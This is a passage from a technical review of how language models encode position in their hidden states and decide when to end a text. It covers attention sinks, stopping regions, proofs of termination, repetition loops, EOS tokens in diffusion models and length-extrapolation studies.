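The position part of a hidden state follows a smooth curve in a few dimensions. In GPT-2 it is nearly at right angles to the context part, so later layers can use one with little interference from the other. In Llama 2, which has no position vectors, the position part is much smaller but still present. In BLOOM, a similar curve appeared even when the input was random tokens, so in that model, at least, the curve doesn't come only from which words tend to appear early in a text.

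The method captures only what shifts the mean, so it misses the shrinking variance that Chi and colleagues describe, which doesn't change the mean. A hidden state with a small position part may therefore still contain substantial information about position.

Dong and colleagues used the same kind of averaging to follow how position spreads through a network. They retrained TinyLlama, a 1.1-billion-parameter model, with different encodings. After the first layer, only about the first four tokens had distinctive position vectors, but by the seventh layer every position had one. When they let each token attend only to the 512 tokens before it, the number of distinct position vectors grew by 512 with every layer. Position information therefore appears to travel forward from the first few tokens.

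They then removed various components from what attention passes on from these tokens. "Similarity" is the cosine similarity between the old and new position vectors of tokens after the 256th.

| Removed | No encoding: similarity | No encoding: perplexity | Rotary: similarity | Rotary: perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| nothing | 1 | 7.56 | 1 | 6.06 |
| tokens 1–4: everything | −0.16 | over 1,000 | 0.84 | 11.98 |
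| tokens 1–4: mean and position part | −0.18 | over 1,000 | 0.85 | 12.28 |
| tokens 1–4: position part only | −0.18 | over 1,000 | 0.17 | over 1,000 |
| tokens 4–256: position part only | 0.90 | 10.23 | 0.99 | 6.11 |

Dong and colleagues conclude that the first tokens act as anchors for all later positions. This is convincing for the model without position encodings, but less so for the rotary model, where removing less does more harm. Removing the first four tokens' entire contribution leaves later position vectors mostly intact and only doubles perplexity, whereas making those tokens contribute what an average token would breaks the model. This is probably because later tokens attend heavily to the first one, so an ordinary contribution from it would outweigh the others. Llama-3-8B behaved the same way, with a perplexity of 17.20 when the contribution was removed entirely and over 1,000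 when it was made average.

Replacing a model's position vectors gives better evidence that it uses them. The version of TinyLlama without positional encodings was trained on texts of 2,048 tokens. Its perplexity on books rose from 11.92 at that length to over 1,000 at 4,096 tokens. Dong and colleagues stretched the position vectors so that the range seen in training covered the longer text, and substituted them at the fourth layer for all but the first four tokens. Perplexity at 4,096 tokens fell to 15.58.

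### Absolute position in rotary models

Rotary encoding registers only distances, which leaves open where the position part of Llama 2 comes from. In *Where does Absolute Position come from in decoder-only Transformers?*, Ruscio, Nanni and Silvestri (2026) fitted the attention scores of newer Llama models, Qwen-2.5 and Mistral with a separate free parameter for every distance, which is the best a purely relative rule can do. In the most affected head, absolute position could explain a further 5% of the variation for Llama, 11% for Qwen and 24% for Mistral. Almost all of this came from the start of the text, and little remained beyond the first 25 tokens.

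Ruscio and colleagues identify two sources, the causal mask and the residual stream. The mask matters even if attention scores depend only on distance, because the softmax divides each token's attention among all the tokens it can see, so the weight on any one of them depends on how many there are. The residual stream may already contain information from earlier layers that varies with position. To separate the two sources, they removed the mask from the trained models and measured the remaining effect. For the first five positions, they attribute 80% of the effect to the mask in Qwen, 62% in Llama and 49% in Mistral. These shares are rough, because they assume that the two contributions add up, and removing the mask from a model trained with one also changes its activations.

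Much of the second source comes from the first token. This token can attend only to itself, so its identity alone determines its hidden state at every layer. Llama and Mistral automatically put the same beginning-of-sequence token in front of every prompt, so that hidden state is the same across prompts, much like the marker in the $1/t$ construction. When Ruscio and colleagues replaced this token's embedding in Llama, the residual-stream component at the first few positions shrank by 40%.

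### The unusual first token

The first token's hidden state has a far larger norm than the others. *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* (Sun, Canziani and colleagues, 2026) reports that in Llama 2 7B and similar models, one or two early blocks add extreme values to a few of this state's coordinates. The residual stream carries these values through most of the network, until blocks near the end cancel them by adding matching values of opposite sign. In the blocks between, normalisation turns the hidden state into nearly the same vector whatever the text. Later tokens direct much of their attention to the first token, making it what researchers call an attention sink.

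A rotary model has to detect the first token before it can treat it differently. *Interpreting the Repeated Token Phenomenon in Large Language Models* (2025) traces this detection to the first attention layer, after which a flat boundary separates first tokens from later ones. A small set of neurons then raises the first token's norm. The same mechanism can fail on a long run of one repeated word, where the repeats attract as much attention as a first token does.

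If a prompt is one token repeated, a rotary model without a start marker computes the same hidden state at every position within each layer, because attention averages identical values and the result equals each of them, whatever the attention weights. Different prompts normally end in different hidden states, but "the the" and "the the the" would end in the same one, which would carry no information about how many tokens came before it.

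A large norm is not a reliable sign of position. When Ning and colleagues fed single tokens to an early Llama model, most of the vocabulary produced very large norms in first position. But Ruscio and colleagues found that in Llama-3.2-1B an uncommon token in first position attracted almost no attention, and that the attention sink followed the beginning-of-sequence token when they moved it to position 8. *Massive Activations in Hybrid Linear Attention Large Language Models* (2026) also reports extreme activations in models that mix recurrent and attention layers. In its example "Summer is warm. Winter is cold.", they occur at "Summer" and at the first full stop.

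It is also uncertain whether the large norm causes the attention sinks. *A Single Layer to Explain Them All* (2026) argues that it does, because sinks appear only in layers after the one where the norm jumps. But when Sun and colleagues changed the normalisation, the extreme values disappeared and the sinks remained. They could also suppress either the extreme values or the sinks without making the model worse at predicting text.

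Position becomes much harder to read from hidden states further into a text. When Ning and colleagues plotted Llama's averaged hidden states, the early positions formed a long tail and the later ones a dense cloud. They couldn't tell whether this came from rotary encoding or from averaging over more and more tokens. In *Through the Bottleneck* (2026), a linear probe on a small model's residual stream had to identify which of 16 equal stretches of a 128-token passage each token was in. It was right 37% of the time, compared with 6% by chance. That is enough for a rough estimate of progress through the passage but far too coarse for an exact count, so a model that has to fit its text into fixed-width lines needs another source of information.

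## What must a hidden state be like for the model to stop?

A model's information about its position can end a text only by changing the output scores, however the model keeps track of it. The model computes these scores from the hidden state in a simple enough way that we can work out exactly which hidden states make it stop.

### The stopping region

Every token $v$ has an output vector $w_v$, one row of the matrix $W_y$, and its score is the dot product $w_v\cdot h$. (In a transformer, $h$ is the vector at the newest position after the last layer and the final normalisation.) EOS therefore beats token $j$ when

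$$(w_{\mathrm{EOS}}-w_j)\cdot h>0$$

The states that satisfy this inequality form a half-space whose boundary passes through the origin. Under greedy decoding, EOS must score higher than every other token, so the model stops when $h$ lies in the intersection of these half-spaces, one for each other token. Dräger calls the comparison with the smallest value the limiting comparison, and its value is the EOS margin.

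Suppose a model has two-dimensional hidden states and three tokens, EOS, *a* and *b*, with output vectors $(1,1)$, $(0,2)$ and $(-1,0)$. EOS has a higher logit than *a* when $h_1>h_2$, and a higher logit than *b* when $2h_1+h_2>0$. The last column gives the probability of EOS after the softmax.

| Hidden state | EOS score | a | b | EOS margin | Greedy choice | EOS probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
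| (1, 2) | 3 | 4 | −1 | −1 | a | 27% |
| (4, 5) | 9 | 10 | −4 | −1 | a | 27% |
| (1, −4) | −3 | −8 | −1 | −2 | b | 12% |
| (2, 1) | 3 | 2 | −2 | 1 | EOS | 73% |
| (4, 2) | 6 | 4 | −4 | 2 | EOS | 88% |

The EOS score alone doesn't determine whether the model stops. It is 3 at both (1, 2) and (2, 1), but the model stops only at the second, and the model continues at the state with the highest EOS score in the table. A hidden state can therefore move towards stopping either because the EOS score rises or because the highest score among the other tokens falls.

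Doubling a hidden state doubles its margin without changing the sign, so under greedy decoding only the direction of $h$ determines whether the model stops. If the output layer also adds a constant to each score, the boundaries no longer pass through the origin and the length of $h$ matters too. The region is also convex, so every point on the line segment between two stopping states is a stopping state. If a plot shows stopping states in two clusters, they still belong to a single region, and the gap only means that the model didn't produce the states in between.

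The region can also be empty. If $w_{\mathrm{EOS}}$ lay exactly halfway between $w_a$ and $w_b$, the EOS score would always be the average of the other two and could never be the highest. A greedy decoder would then never stop, however much information about the ending its hidden states contained. If the region is not empty, the number of steps a state takes to reach it, called the hitting time, depends on how the network updates its states.

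### Stopping by chance

When the model samples, no sharp boundary separates the hidden states where it stops from those where it continues. At (1, 2) it would stop 27% of the time, and at (4, 2) it would continue 12% of the time. Cheng, Tian and Xu (2026), in *Fine-Tuned Language Models Exhibit Improved Information Conveyance*, prove that sampling a token is equivalent to making two draws. The first decides whether to stop, and if the model doesn't stop, the second picks one of the other tokens.

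The EOS probability $p_t$ thus acts as what statisticians call a hazard, the chance that something ends at step $t$ given that it has lasted until then. The probability that a text is still going after $T$ steps is

$$\prod_{t=1}^{T}(1-p_t)$$

With a constant hazard of 1%, about 37% of texts get past 100 tokens and 0.7% get past 500.

The chance of never stopping is the limit of this product as $T$ grows. In *A Measure-Theoretic Characterization of Tight Language Models* (2022), Du, Torroba Hennigen and colleagues show that if every $p_t$ is below 1, the limit is zero exactly when the $p_t$ add up to infinity. If the sum is infinite, the limit is zero because $1-p\le e^{-p}$, which makes the product at most $e^{-\sum p_t}$. If the sum is finite, the $p_t$ after some step add up to less than one half. The chance of stopping after that step can't exceed their sum, so more than half of the texts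 that get that far never end.

It follows that a hazard can shrink towards zero and still end every text, provided it shrinks slowly enough. The table compares two cases.

| Steps | Still going if $p_t=1/(t+1)$ | Still going if $p_t=1/(t+1)^2$ |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9.1% | 54.5% |
| 100 | 0.99% | 50.5% |
| 1,000 | 0.10% | 50.05% |

In the first case the product is $\frac12\cdot\frac23\cdot\frac34\cdots=\frac{1}{T+1}$, which goes to zero, so every text ends with probability 1. Very long texts are still common enough to make the average length infinite. In the second case the product is $\frac{T+2}{2(T+1)}$, which goes to $\frac12$, so half of all texts never end.

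In a real model, the hazard depends on the text's content as well as its length. To apply the test, Du and colleagues average the EOS probability at step $t$ over all texts that have not yet ended, weighting each by its probability. They call a model tight if its finite texts have a total probability of 1. *The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models* (2026) also notes that if stopping isn't certain, some of the model's probability goes to infinite sequences.

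An unbounded counter, like those that help recurrent networks track brackets, can cause such a leak. Du and colleagues describe a network whose single hidden unit starts at 0 and rises by 1 with each token. The score for continuing equals the count, and the EOS score stays at 0, so the EOS probability falls from 50% to 27%, 12%, 5% and so on, exponentially. Although it never reaches zero, only about 70% of texts end. If the hidden unit instead grows like the logarithm of the step number, the EOS probability at step $t$ is $1/(t+1)$ and every text ends.

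### Why bounded states guarantee an ending

Most networks don't have this problem, because they compute their scores from bounded hidden states. In *Consistency of a Recurrent Language Model With Respect to Incomplete Decoding* (2020), Welleck, Kulikov and colleagues prove that bounded states are enough for generation to stop with probability 1 under pure sampling. If $h$ can't grow beyond a certain size, neither can the gap between the score of EOS and those of other tokens. The EOS probability therefore stays above some $\xi>0$, and the chance of generation continuing past $t$ steps is at most $(1-\xi)^t$, which goes to zero as $t$ grows.

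This covers plain $\tanh$ networks, GRUs and LSTMs. The values in an LSTM's memory cell can grow without limit, but the scores depend on the output vector, whose entries stay between −1 and 1. Du and colleagues prove that any transformer with a fixed number of layers is also tight. Its embeddings come from a bounded set, and a fixed stack of continuous layers maps a bounded set to a bounded set, however many tokens there are.

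The floor can be extremely low, though. Suppose no token's score ever exceeds the EOS score by more than $B$. With $V$ tokens in the vocabulary, the EOS probability is at least

$$\frac{1}{1+(V-1)e^{B}}$$

For $V=50{,}000$ and $B=10$, this is about one in a billion. The theorem therefore guarantees that a text will end, but not that it will end within a practical length.

Du and colleagues show that a recurrent network remains tight even without strict bounds, as long as the gap grows no faster than $\log t$. Each other token is then at most $t$ times as probable as EOS, so the hazard is at least $1/(1+(V-1)t)$, and these lower bounds add up to infinity. All these proofs require a softmax, which gives every token a positive probability, so they don't cover output functions that can set a token's probability to exactly zero.

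### When the decoder rules out EOS

Many decoding methods do set probabilities to zero. In a small model based on an example from Du and colleagues, every text starts with *a*. After an *a*, the next token is *a* with probability 70%, *b* with 20% and EOS with 10%. After a *b*, it is *b* with 90% and EOS with 10%. Every sampled text ends, since the probability of EOS is 10% at each step. But greedy decoding always picks *a*, the most likely token, so it never stops.

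Welleck and colleagues call a decoding method incomplete if it excludes some tokens at every step. Greedy decoding is incomplete, as are beam search, which keeps a few of the most probable partial texts, and top-k sampling, which draws from the $k$ most probable tokens. Nucleus (top-p) sampling draws from the smallest set of top tokens whose total probability reaches a threshold. At (1, −4) in the example above, b has a probability of 88%, so a nucleus sampler with a threshold of 0.8 would keep only b, and the 12% chance of stopping would become zero. Top-k sampling can stop in more states than greedy decoding can, because EOS only has to rank among the top $k$ instead of first.

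Welleck and colleagues proved that bounded hidden states don't guarantee stopping when a decoder excludes unlikely tokens. They constructed a $\tanh$ network in which every ordinary token has a positive score and EOS always has a negative one. Under pure sampling, its texts end with probability 1, but EOS is always the least probable token, so a decoder that drops even that one token never stops.

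They then measured how often trained models fail to stop. Recurrent networks trained on Wikipedia sentences had to continue a ten-token prompt. Output that reached 1,500 tokens, more than ten times the length of the longest training sequence, counted as non-terminating. With greedy decoding, this happened in 12.35% of cases for $\tanh$ networks and 1.53% for LSTMs. With nucleus sampling at the very low threshold of 0.2, the rates were 0.06% and 0.13%, and with pure sampling they were zero. A small GPT-2, fine-tuned on Wikipedia and decoded greedily, failed to stop within 500 tokens in 37.91% of cases. Because that limit is much shorter, this rate isn't directly comparable with the others.

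The simplest remedy is to keep EOS among the candidates at every step, which restores the guarantee for top-k and nucleus sampling. It can't help greedy decoding, which has only one candidate. For that case Welleck and colleagues changed the model itself, so that its EOS probability is

$$p_t=1-\prod_{s=0}^{t}\sigma_s,\qquad \sigma_s\le 1-\varepsilon$$

where each $\sigma_s$ comes from the hidden state at step $s$. Every step multiplies in another factor below 1, so $p_t$ can only rise. Once it passes one half, EOS is necessarily the top token. With $\varepsilon=0.001$ this happens after 693 tokens at the latest, and with $\varepsilon=0.0001$ after about 6,900, which explains why a few texts still reached the limit of 1,500 at the smaller setting.

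This method reduced non-termination in GPT-2 to zero but raised its perplexity from 20.92 to 27.25. Some increase is to be expected, because the method forces the EOS probability to rise steadily, while in language a sentence can often end at one word but not at the next. *A Non-monotonic Self-terminating Language Model* instead lets the EOS probability go up and down as long as it converges to 1, and the resulting perplexity is close to that of an ordinary model.

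### Endless answers in models of 2025 and 2026

When recent models fail to stop, they usually repeat a phrase until they reach the token limit. *When Do Repetition Loops Lock?* (Chen and Wang, 2026) analyses these loops with the same mathematics. Let $q$ be the probability the model gives to the token that continues the loop. Any other token, EOS or not, breaks the repetition, so $1-q$ serves as the hazard. Under pure sampling, escape is always possible. Greedy decoding makes it impossible once $q$ exceeds the probability of every other token, and nucleus sampling with a threshold above one half does so once $q$ reaches the threshold. For example, when $q$ and the threshold are both 0.9, nucleus sampling reduces the chance of escape from 10% to zero.

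Models reach such thresholds because they become more confident with each repetition. Chen and Wang fed eleven open models sentences and other short passages repeated up to 200 times. Under nucleus sampling at 0.9, between 71% and 100% of the passages were locked throughout the last ten repetitions, compared with none under pure sampling. The repetitions were part of the input, so the experiment measures how hard it is to leave a loop, not how often models enter one.

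How often models loop depends heavily on the model, the task and the decoding method. Pipis, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Wait, Wait, Wait... Why Do Reasoning Models Loop?*, tested reasoning models on competition mathematics. With greedy decoding, OpenThinker3-1.5B looped in 30% of its responses, while QwQ-32B, the larger "teacher" model whose outputs it was trained on, looped in 4%. A student that had learned its teacher's behaviour perfectly would not loop more than the teacher, so Pipis and colleagues attribute the extra looping to errors in learning. Sampling at a higher temperature, which makes less probable tokens more likely, removed most loops, but the small models' responses were still longer than the teacher's.

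Duan, Pang and colleagues (2026), in *Circular Reasoning*, wrote 700 problems intended to provoke loops, such as long divisions and logical paradoxes. A 7-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 looped 62% of the time. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.1, both since superseded, looped between 5% and 7% of the time, and never on two ordinary benchmarks. Newer open models also loop in practical use. In *ExpConCAD* (2026), a system that turns descriptions into 3D designs, Qwen3.5-27B repeated itself until its context window was full in 8.5% to 10% of samples, whereas GPT-5 never did.

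Duan and colleagues also compared hidden states at the same token in successive rounds of a loop. The cosine similarity between these states rose to almost 1, and the differences in their length vanished. The model then resembles a recurrent network that has returned to an earlier state, so the EOS margins should barely change from one round to the next.

A common countermeasure against loops is to subtract a penalty from the scores of tokens that have already appeared, which shifts the boundaries of the stopping region instead of moving the hidden state. Chen and Wang prove that a penalty with an upper limit only raises the confidence at which a loop locks, while one that keeps growing can guarantee escape. When they extended an existing method with a penalty that grows exponentially with the number of repetitions, the number of loops that ran to the token limit fell from 150 to 0 in 1,800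 generations. Penalties can also backfire. *When Can One Neuron Fix Repetition Loops in LLMs?* (2026) reports that a strong one led a small model to produce increasingly broken code, and that 22 of 30 attempts at one program ran to the maximum length.

### EOS tokens in diffusion models

Masked diffusion models start with a fixed number of masked positions and fill in several at a time, in any order. Because they don't write from left to right, they have no step at which they stop. If the answer is shorter than the space, they fill the rest with EOS tokens, and the first one marks the end.

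Han (2026) shows in *Sampler Drift and Learning Error in Self-Distilled Masked Diffusion Language Models* that filling several positions at once can disrupt this arrangement. Suppose the answer should end before the next four positions in 10% of cases and continue through all four in the rest. Decoding one token at a time gives either four EOS tokens or four words. If the model fills all four positions at once, it draws each token independently, with a 10% chance of EOS. All four are then words in only $0.9^4=66\%$ of cases, and in 26% a word follows an EOS token. Han proves that this is the worst case when the EOS probability does not depend on which words appear. If the model fills at most $n$ positions per step, a probability $P$ of having no EOS before a given point can then fall to $P^n$ but no lower.

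Training on such outputs can make the problem much worse. After four rounds of training on its own answers, LLaDA-8B's first EOS token had moved from position 199 to position 47 on average, while text continued after it. Han estimates that errors in learning contributed about as much as parallel decoding to the shift in the first round.

The EOS tokens in the tail also affect the answer, because these models attend in both directions. In *Diffusion LLMs can think EoS-by-EoS*, Breckner and Schuster (2026) kept the number of masked positions and decoding steps fixed and added between 1 and 128 EOS tokens at the end. With 128 instead of 1, LLaDA1.5 solved about 10% more small Sudokus and Dream about 3% more. A newer model, LLaDA2.0-mini, hardly benefited, probably because its training led it to attend mainly to nearby and earlier text.

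They then used activation patching on the first two models. While the model worked on one problem, they replaced the hidden states at 16 trailing EOS tokens with those from another problem, such as the same sum with plus and minus swapped. LLaDA1.5 most often gave the answer to the other sum. Dream usually gave neither answer, but it gave the other sum's answer more often than the original one. Results were similar for questions about the contents of boxes. For Sudoku the evidence is unclear, because the paper counts the intervention as a success but describes the patched outputs as closer to the original answers.

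Breckner and Schuster conclude that the models use EOS tokens as a hidden scratchpad. The patching shows that the answer depends on information at those positions, but that information could be quite simple. Patching could change the answer to an arithmetic problem even if the EOS states carried only a copy of the plus and minus signs and the arithmetic took place elsewhere.

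## What does training a model to predict the end do to its hidden states?

To stop at the right point, a model has to move its hidden state into the stopping region there and keep it out everywhere else. Training to predict EOS therefore pushes a network to store information that distinguishes the end from other points in a sequence, and the simplest such information is often elapsed position. In 2020 Newman and colleagues found that networks often handle long sequences better if they never learn to predict the end. They explained this with two patterns in the hidden states, which they named length manifolds and length attractors.

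### Training with and without EOS

Length extrapolation means performing correctly on sequences longer than any seen in training. It requires a model to produce the right tokens and to end in the right place. Ordinary scoring tests both together, so an answer whose tokens are all correct can score as badly as nonsense if it ends one token early. To measure only whether the model produces the right tokens, Newman and colleagues trained each network in two ways, once with EOS after every training sequence, as usual, and once without EOS, so that the network never learned to predict an end.

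A network trained without EOS can't end its own output, so the length-oracle evaluation makes every network continue past the end of the correct answer, then cuts the output at the best place. To keep networks trained with EOS from stopping, the evaluator sets the probability of EOS to zero at every step. For example, if the correct output is "turn left, walk, turn left, walk" and a network produces "turn left, walk, turn left, walk, walk, jump", the answer counts as fully correct because the first four actions are right. If learning to predict the end affected only the decision to stop, both kinds of network should do equally well in this evaluation.

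### Brackets and length manifolds

The first task used strings with two kinds of brackets, nested at most four, six or eight deep. The networks were single-layer LSTMs with 20, 30 or 40 hidden units. They read complete strings, so there was no output to cut. Wherever a bracket could close, a network passed if it gave the correct closing bracket more than 80% of the probability it gave to both kinds of closing bracket combined. Newman and colleagues computed the pass rate for each distance between an opening bracket and its partner, then averaged the rates, so rare long distances counted as much as common short ones.

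All the networks scored perfectly at the lengths they had trained on. The table shows their median scores over five runs on strings about ten times longer.

| Maximum depth | Training lengths | Test lengths | With EOS | Without EOS | Without EOS, random cutoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 88–116 | 950–1,050 | 0.60 | 0.86 | 1.00 |
| 6 | 184–228 | 1,840–2,280 | 0.68 | 0.98 | 1.00 |
| 8 | 328–396 | 3,280–3,960 | 0.68 | 0.96 | 1.00 |

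The last column comes from an extra experiment. Every training string ended with all its brackets closed, which made closing brackets more common near the end and revealed something about length even without EOS. Deleting a random number of tokens from the end of each string removed this clue, and the networks stopped making mistakes.

Perplexity followed the same pattern. At depth 4, the networks with and without EOS had almost equal perplexity at training lengths (2.39 and 2.38), but on the long strings it was 7.09 with EOS and 2.93 without.

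To find out why, Newman and colleagues plotted the hidden states along their top two PCA directions. In both conditions, the states formed clusters according to which brackets were still open, and the hidden state jumped between clusters as the network read a string. In the networks trained with EOS, the clusters were also stretched out, with states from early in a string at one end and states from late in the string at the other. These stretched clusters are the length manifolds. On strings longer than those in training, these networks' states gathered at the ends of the clusters or fell outside them. In the networks trained without EOS, the clusters were not stretched at training lengths and were only somewhat stretched on the longer strings.

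Newman and colleagues suspect that the network's updates break down near the tips because training never took it any further. The LSTM's equations suggest one way this could happen. Suppose one cell counts tokens in steps of 0.005, and another cell, which stores an open bracket, has a forget gate that depends on the counter's output:

$$f_t=\sigma\big(6-6\tanh(0.005\,t)\big)$$

Here $\sigma$ maps any number to the range from 0 to 1. At token 100 the gate is 0.96, and the stored bracket keeps about two thirds of its strength over the next ten tokens. By token 1,000 the $\tanh$ has levelled off near 1 and the gate has dropped to 0.5, so the bracket keeps only 0.1% of its strength over ten tokens. Training on strings of about 100 tokens would do little to correct this dependence on position. The levelling off would also make late states bunch together at one end of a cluster, much as they do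 in the plots.

The networks did keep track of where a string may end. The states with no open brackets formed a separate cluster, which is why the linear probe described earlier could find them. On the long strings, its accuracy was 90%, 95% and 97% for the three depths in networks trained with EOS, and 92%, 100% and 100% in those trained without it. Based on this, Newman and colleagues suggest that a network could learn its content without EOS and leave the ending to a separate classifier. But the probe only identifies places where a string is allowed to end. At depth 4, a string of 1,000 brackets has roughly 125 such places, and something else would have to choose among them.

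### SCAN and length attractors

The second task came from SCAN, a dataset that Brenden Lake and Marco Baroni published in 2018. The network reads an instruction such as "walk left twice" and writes the matching actions, "turn left, walk, turn left, walk". In the standard test of length extrapolation, the network trains on outputs of up to 22 actions and has to produce longer ones, up to 48 actions.

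About 80% of the instructions in this test contain a phrase like "walk around left thrice", which takes 24 actions and so never appears in training. A network can fail on these instructions because it has never seen the pattern, regardless of how it handles length. Newman and colleagues therefore also tried ten higher cutoffs, from 24 to 40, so that the training data would include some of these phrases. The table gives the percentage of outputs that were entirely correct, again as medians of five runs.

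| Network | Longest training output | With EOS, stopping by itself | With EOS, length oracle | Without EOS, length oracle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM | 22 | 16 | 18 | 61 |
| LSTM | 26 | 61 | 71 | 83 |
| LSTM | 33 | 45 | 74 | 99 |
| LSTM | 40 | 85 | 95 | 100 |
| Transformer | 22 | 0 | 53 | 58 |
| Transformer | 26 | 0 | 76 | 82 |
| Transformer | 33 | 0 | 77 | 100 |
| Transformer | 40 | 0 | 97 | 100 |

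At the 22-action cutoff, the transformer and the LSTM fail for different reasons. The transformer fails mainly because it stops in the wrong place. Its score rises from 0% to 53% when the evaluator prevents it from stopping on its own, and training it without EOS adds only another five points. Preventing the LSTM from stopping adds just two points, but training it without EOS adds another 43. Evidently, an LSTM trained with EOS could not continue properly even when the evaluator kept it from ending.

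In the PCA plots, the LSTM's hidden states moved between clusters that corresponded to different actions until EOS became the most probable token. From then on they stayed in one cluster, which Newman and colleagues call a length attractor. When EOS was blocked, the network tended to repeat its last action or write unrelated ones. The network trained without EOS had no such cluster, and its states kept moving at the points where the other network's had stopped. These plots can't show whether the cluster is an attractor in the strict sense, meaning one that pulls in every nearby state.

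Length alone also seems unlikely to send the states there. "Look around left thrice" requires 24 actions, eight for each time around. In one example from Newman and colleagues, the LSTM trained with EOS got the first 16 right and then went wrong. "Look around left twice" would have ended at exactly that point, which is well within the 22 actions seen in training. In another example, they fed the network the correct actions of a 48-action sequence, and its state reached the cluster only at position 33. They take this as a sign that the network can extrapolate to some extent but that the cluster interferes. In the first example at least, the completion of a familiar command explains the timing of the error better than the number of actions does.

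A network might get stuck at this point because nothing follows EOS in training, so training never corrects how it continues from a state in which EOS is the right answer. A network trained without EOS has no such states, which partly explains why its plots show no EOS cluster.

Newman and colleagues also point to an earlier result from Lake and Baroni. A small GRU trained with EOS, but not allowed to use it in the test, got 60.2% right at the 22-action cutoff, about the same as the LSTM trained without EOS. GRUs are worse at counting than LSTMs, so perhaps they don't learn length attractors, but nobody looked at the GRU's hidden states to check.

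### Translation

The third task was translation from German to English, with 500,000 sentence pairs and cutoffs of 10, 15 and 25 tokens. The researchers removed punctuation at the end of sentences because it could have served as a substitute for EOS. They scored the output with BLEU, which measures overlap with a human translation on a scale from 0 to 100. Here the length oracle chose the length with the best BLEU score among those within seven tokens of the human translation's length. The scores are for sentences longer than the cutoff.

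| Network | Cutoff | With EOS, stopping by itself | With EOS, length oracle | Without EOS, length oracle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM | 10 | 1.75 | 4.64 | 5.14 |
| LSTM | 15 | 7.24 | 11.75 | 12.53 |
| LSTM | 25 | 16.19 | 20.34 | 20.12 |
| Transformer | 10 | 1.27 | 4.87 | 4.65 |
| Transformer | 15 | 5.16 | 10.37 | 11.65 |
| Transformer | 25 | 13.32 | 17.14 | 17.39 |

Stopping in the wrong place clearly hurt, since the oracle improved every score by about three to five points, compared with only about one point on sentences of familiar length. But training without EOS helped in only four of the six comparisons, and by at most 1.28 points. Newman and colleagues suggest that real sentences contain many subtler clues to length, which both kinds of network pick up. If so, removing the EOS token removes only one clue among many, and the large effects in the bracket and SCAN experiments may be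 weak evidence about models trained on ordinary text.

### Do length manifolds cause the failure?

The title of the 2020 paper blames the EOS decision, but the bracket experiment made tracking length unusually useful. At depth 4, all training strings had between 88 and 116 brackets. Such a string has no open brackets about once every eight tokens, so it could end at roughly 11 points before position 88, but no training string did. A network that ignored length would have to give EOS a probability of about 8% at each possible ending, while one that tracked length could give it zero before position 88 and about one half afterwards. Tracking length was therefore the right strategy for these strings, and nothing in the training data indicated that much longer ones would follow.

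A natural control would be to train with EOS on strings that have the same small chance of ending, say 1%, whenever all brackets are closed. Position would then not help predict the end. If length manifolds still formed and the networks still failed on long strings, the cause would be EOS itself. If not, the cause would be the narrow range of lengths in the original training strings.

Networks trained without EOS can still track length. The bracket networks still showed some stretching, and on SCAN both kinds of network tracked position, as expected, because following "thrice" requires keeping track of how much has already been done. The random-cutoff experiment is the best evidence that clues to the ending do harm, since removing the last of them led to perfect scores. But it also trained the networks on strings that broke off at any depth of nesting and covered a wider range of lengths,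 and this variety could have helped too.

The plots show only the top two PCA directions, which cover 67.5% of the variance in the bracket networks trained with EOS and 62.3% in those trained without. For SCAN, they cover 29.8% and 27.8%. In the translation networks they cover only 3%, so Newman and colleagues didn't publish those plots. The states that seem to stay still in the length attractor could therefore be moving in directions the plot doesn't show. All the published plots are of LSTMs, so they provide no evidence that transformers form either structure.

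Most importantly, the study includes no causal intervention on a hidden state. The stretched clusters and the errors appear in the same networks, which could mean that the stretching causes the errors or that both have another cause. A direct test would shift a state from position 1,000 back along its cluster to where states from position 100 lie, and check whether the network then closes the next bracket correctly. Newman and colleagues proposed a different experiment, penalising the network during training for making position readable, but did not carry it out.

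### Later work on premature endings

A year later, Csordás, Irie and Schmidhuber (2021), in *The Devil is in the Detail*, traced the transformer's failure on SCAN mostly to its absolute position vectors. At position 30, a network that trained on 22 positions receives a vector it has never had to work with. They replaced these vectors with relative encodings, which register only the distance between tokens, and trained with EOS as usual. The networks had to stop by themselves:

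| Longest training output | Absolute positions | Relative positions | Relative positions, same weights in every layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 22 | 0% | 20% | 20% |
| 25 | 19% | 31% | 71% |
| 26 | 29% | 61% | 100% |
| 27 | 30% | 100% | 100% |
| 40 | 0% | 100% | 100% |

From a cutoff of 27 on, these networks did at least as well in nearly every case as Newman and colleagues' transformers trained without EOS, even though those transformers had the length oracle. So a network can learn to predict EOS and still extrapolate extremely well to longer sequences, at least on this task. The weak results at low cutoffs are probably due more to the missing "around left thrice" pattern than to length. Since transformers can recover position from the causal mask alone, a network with relative encodings can still represent position, but the encodings no longer supply it in a form that abruptly becomes unfamiliar.

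Models can produce outputs that are too long as well as stop too early. In *Sequence Length is a Domain*, Variš and Bojar (2021) trained transformers to copy strings of 11 to 15 characters. The models copied new strings of that length perfectly and failed on every string of 16 to 20, but they also copied only 62.6% of strings with up to 10 characters. In English-to-Czech translation, a model trained only on sentences of 71 to 80 tokens gave translations of very short sentences that were up to ten times too long. When Variš and Bojar joined two or three short sentences into training examples of 51 to 60 tokens, a model trained on them handled real sentences of that length about as well as one trained on real long sentences. These experiments didn't separate stopping errors from content errors, but the difficulty of long sentences alone doesn't easily explain why outputs drifted towards the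 training length in both directions.

One remedy makes the network track length more closely. Shi and colleagues, who studied why translation systems favour empty outputs, gave each sentence length its own EOS token, 512 in all. The system could then stop after seven words only by choosing the token for seven-word sentences. In a wide search for the most probable translation, the share of empty German-to-English translations fell from 52.5% to 2.5%. The method can't help with lengths missing from the training data, because their EOS tokens were never the correct output during training.

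Image captioning shows a similar problem in more recent models. Mohamed and Kementchedjhieva (2025), in *The Devil is in the EOS*, worked with models that had learned to describe pictures from captions of about ten words and stopped at that length, although their language components could write much longer texts. They compared two ways of getting more detail. One simply blocked EOS while the model was writing. The other continued training with a single aim, to lower the probability of EOS at the end of the model's own captions. PaliGemma, one of the three models, produced the following on a set of detailed captions, with GPT-4 rating coherence from 1 to 5:

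| PaliGemma | Average words | Coherence |
|---|---|---|
| unchanged | 10 | 3.59 |
| EOS blocked | 33 | 1.89 |
| further training against EOS | 21 | 3.25 |

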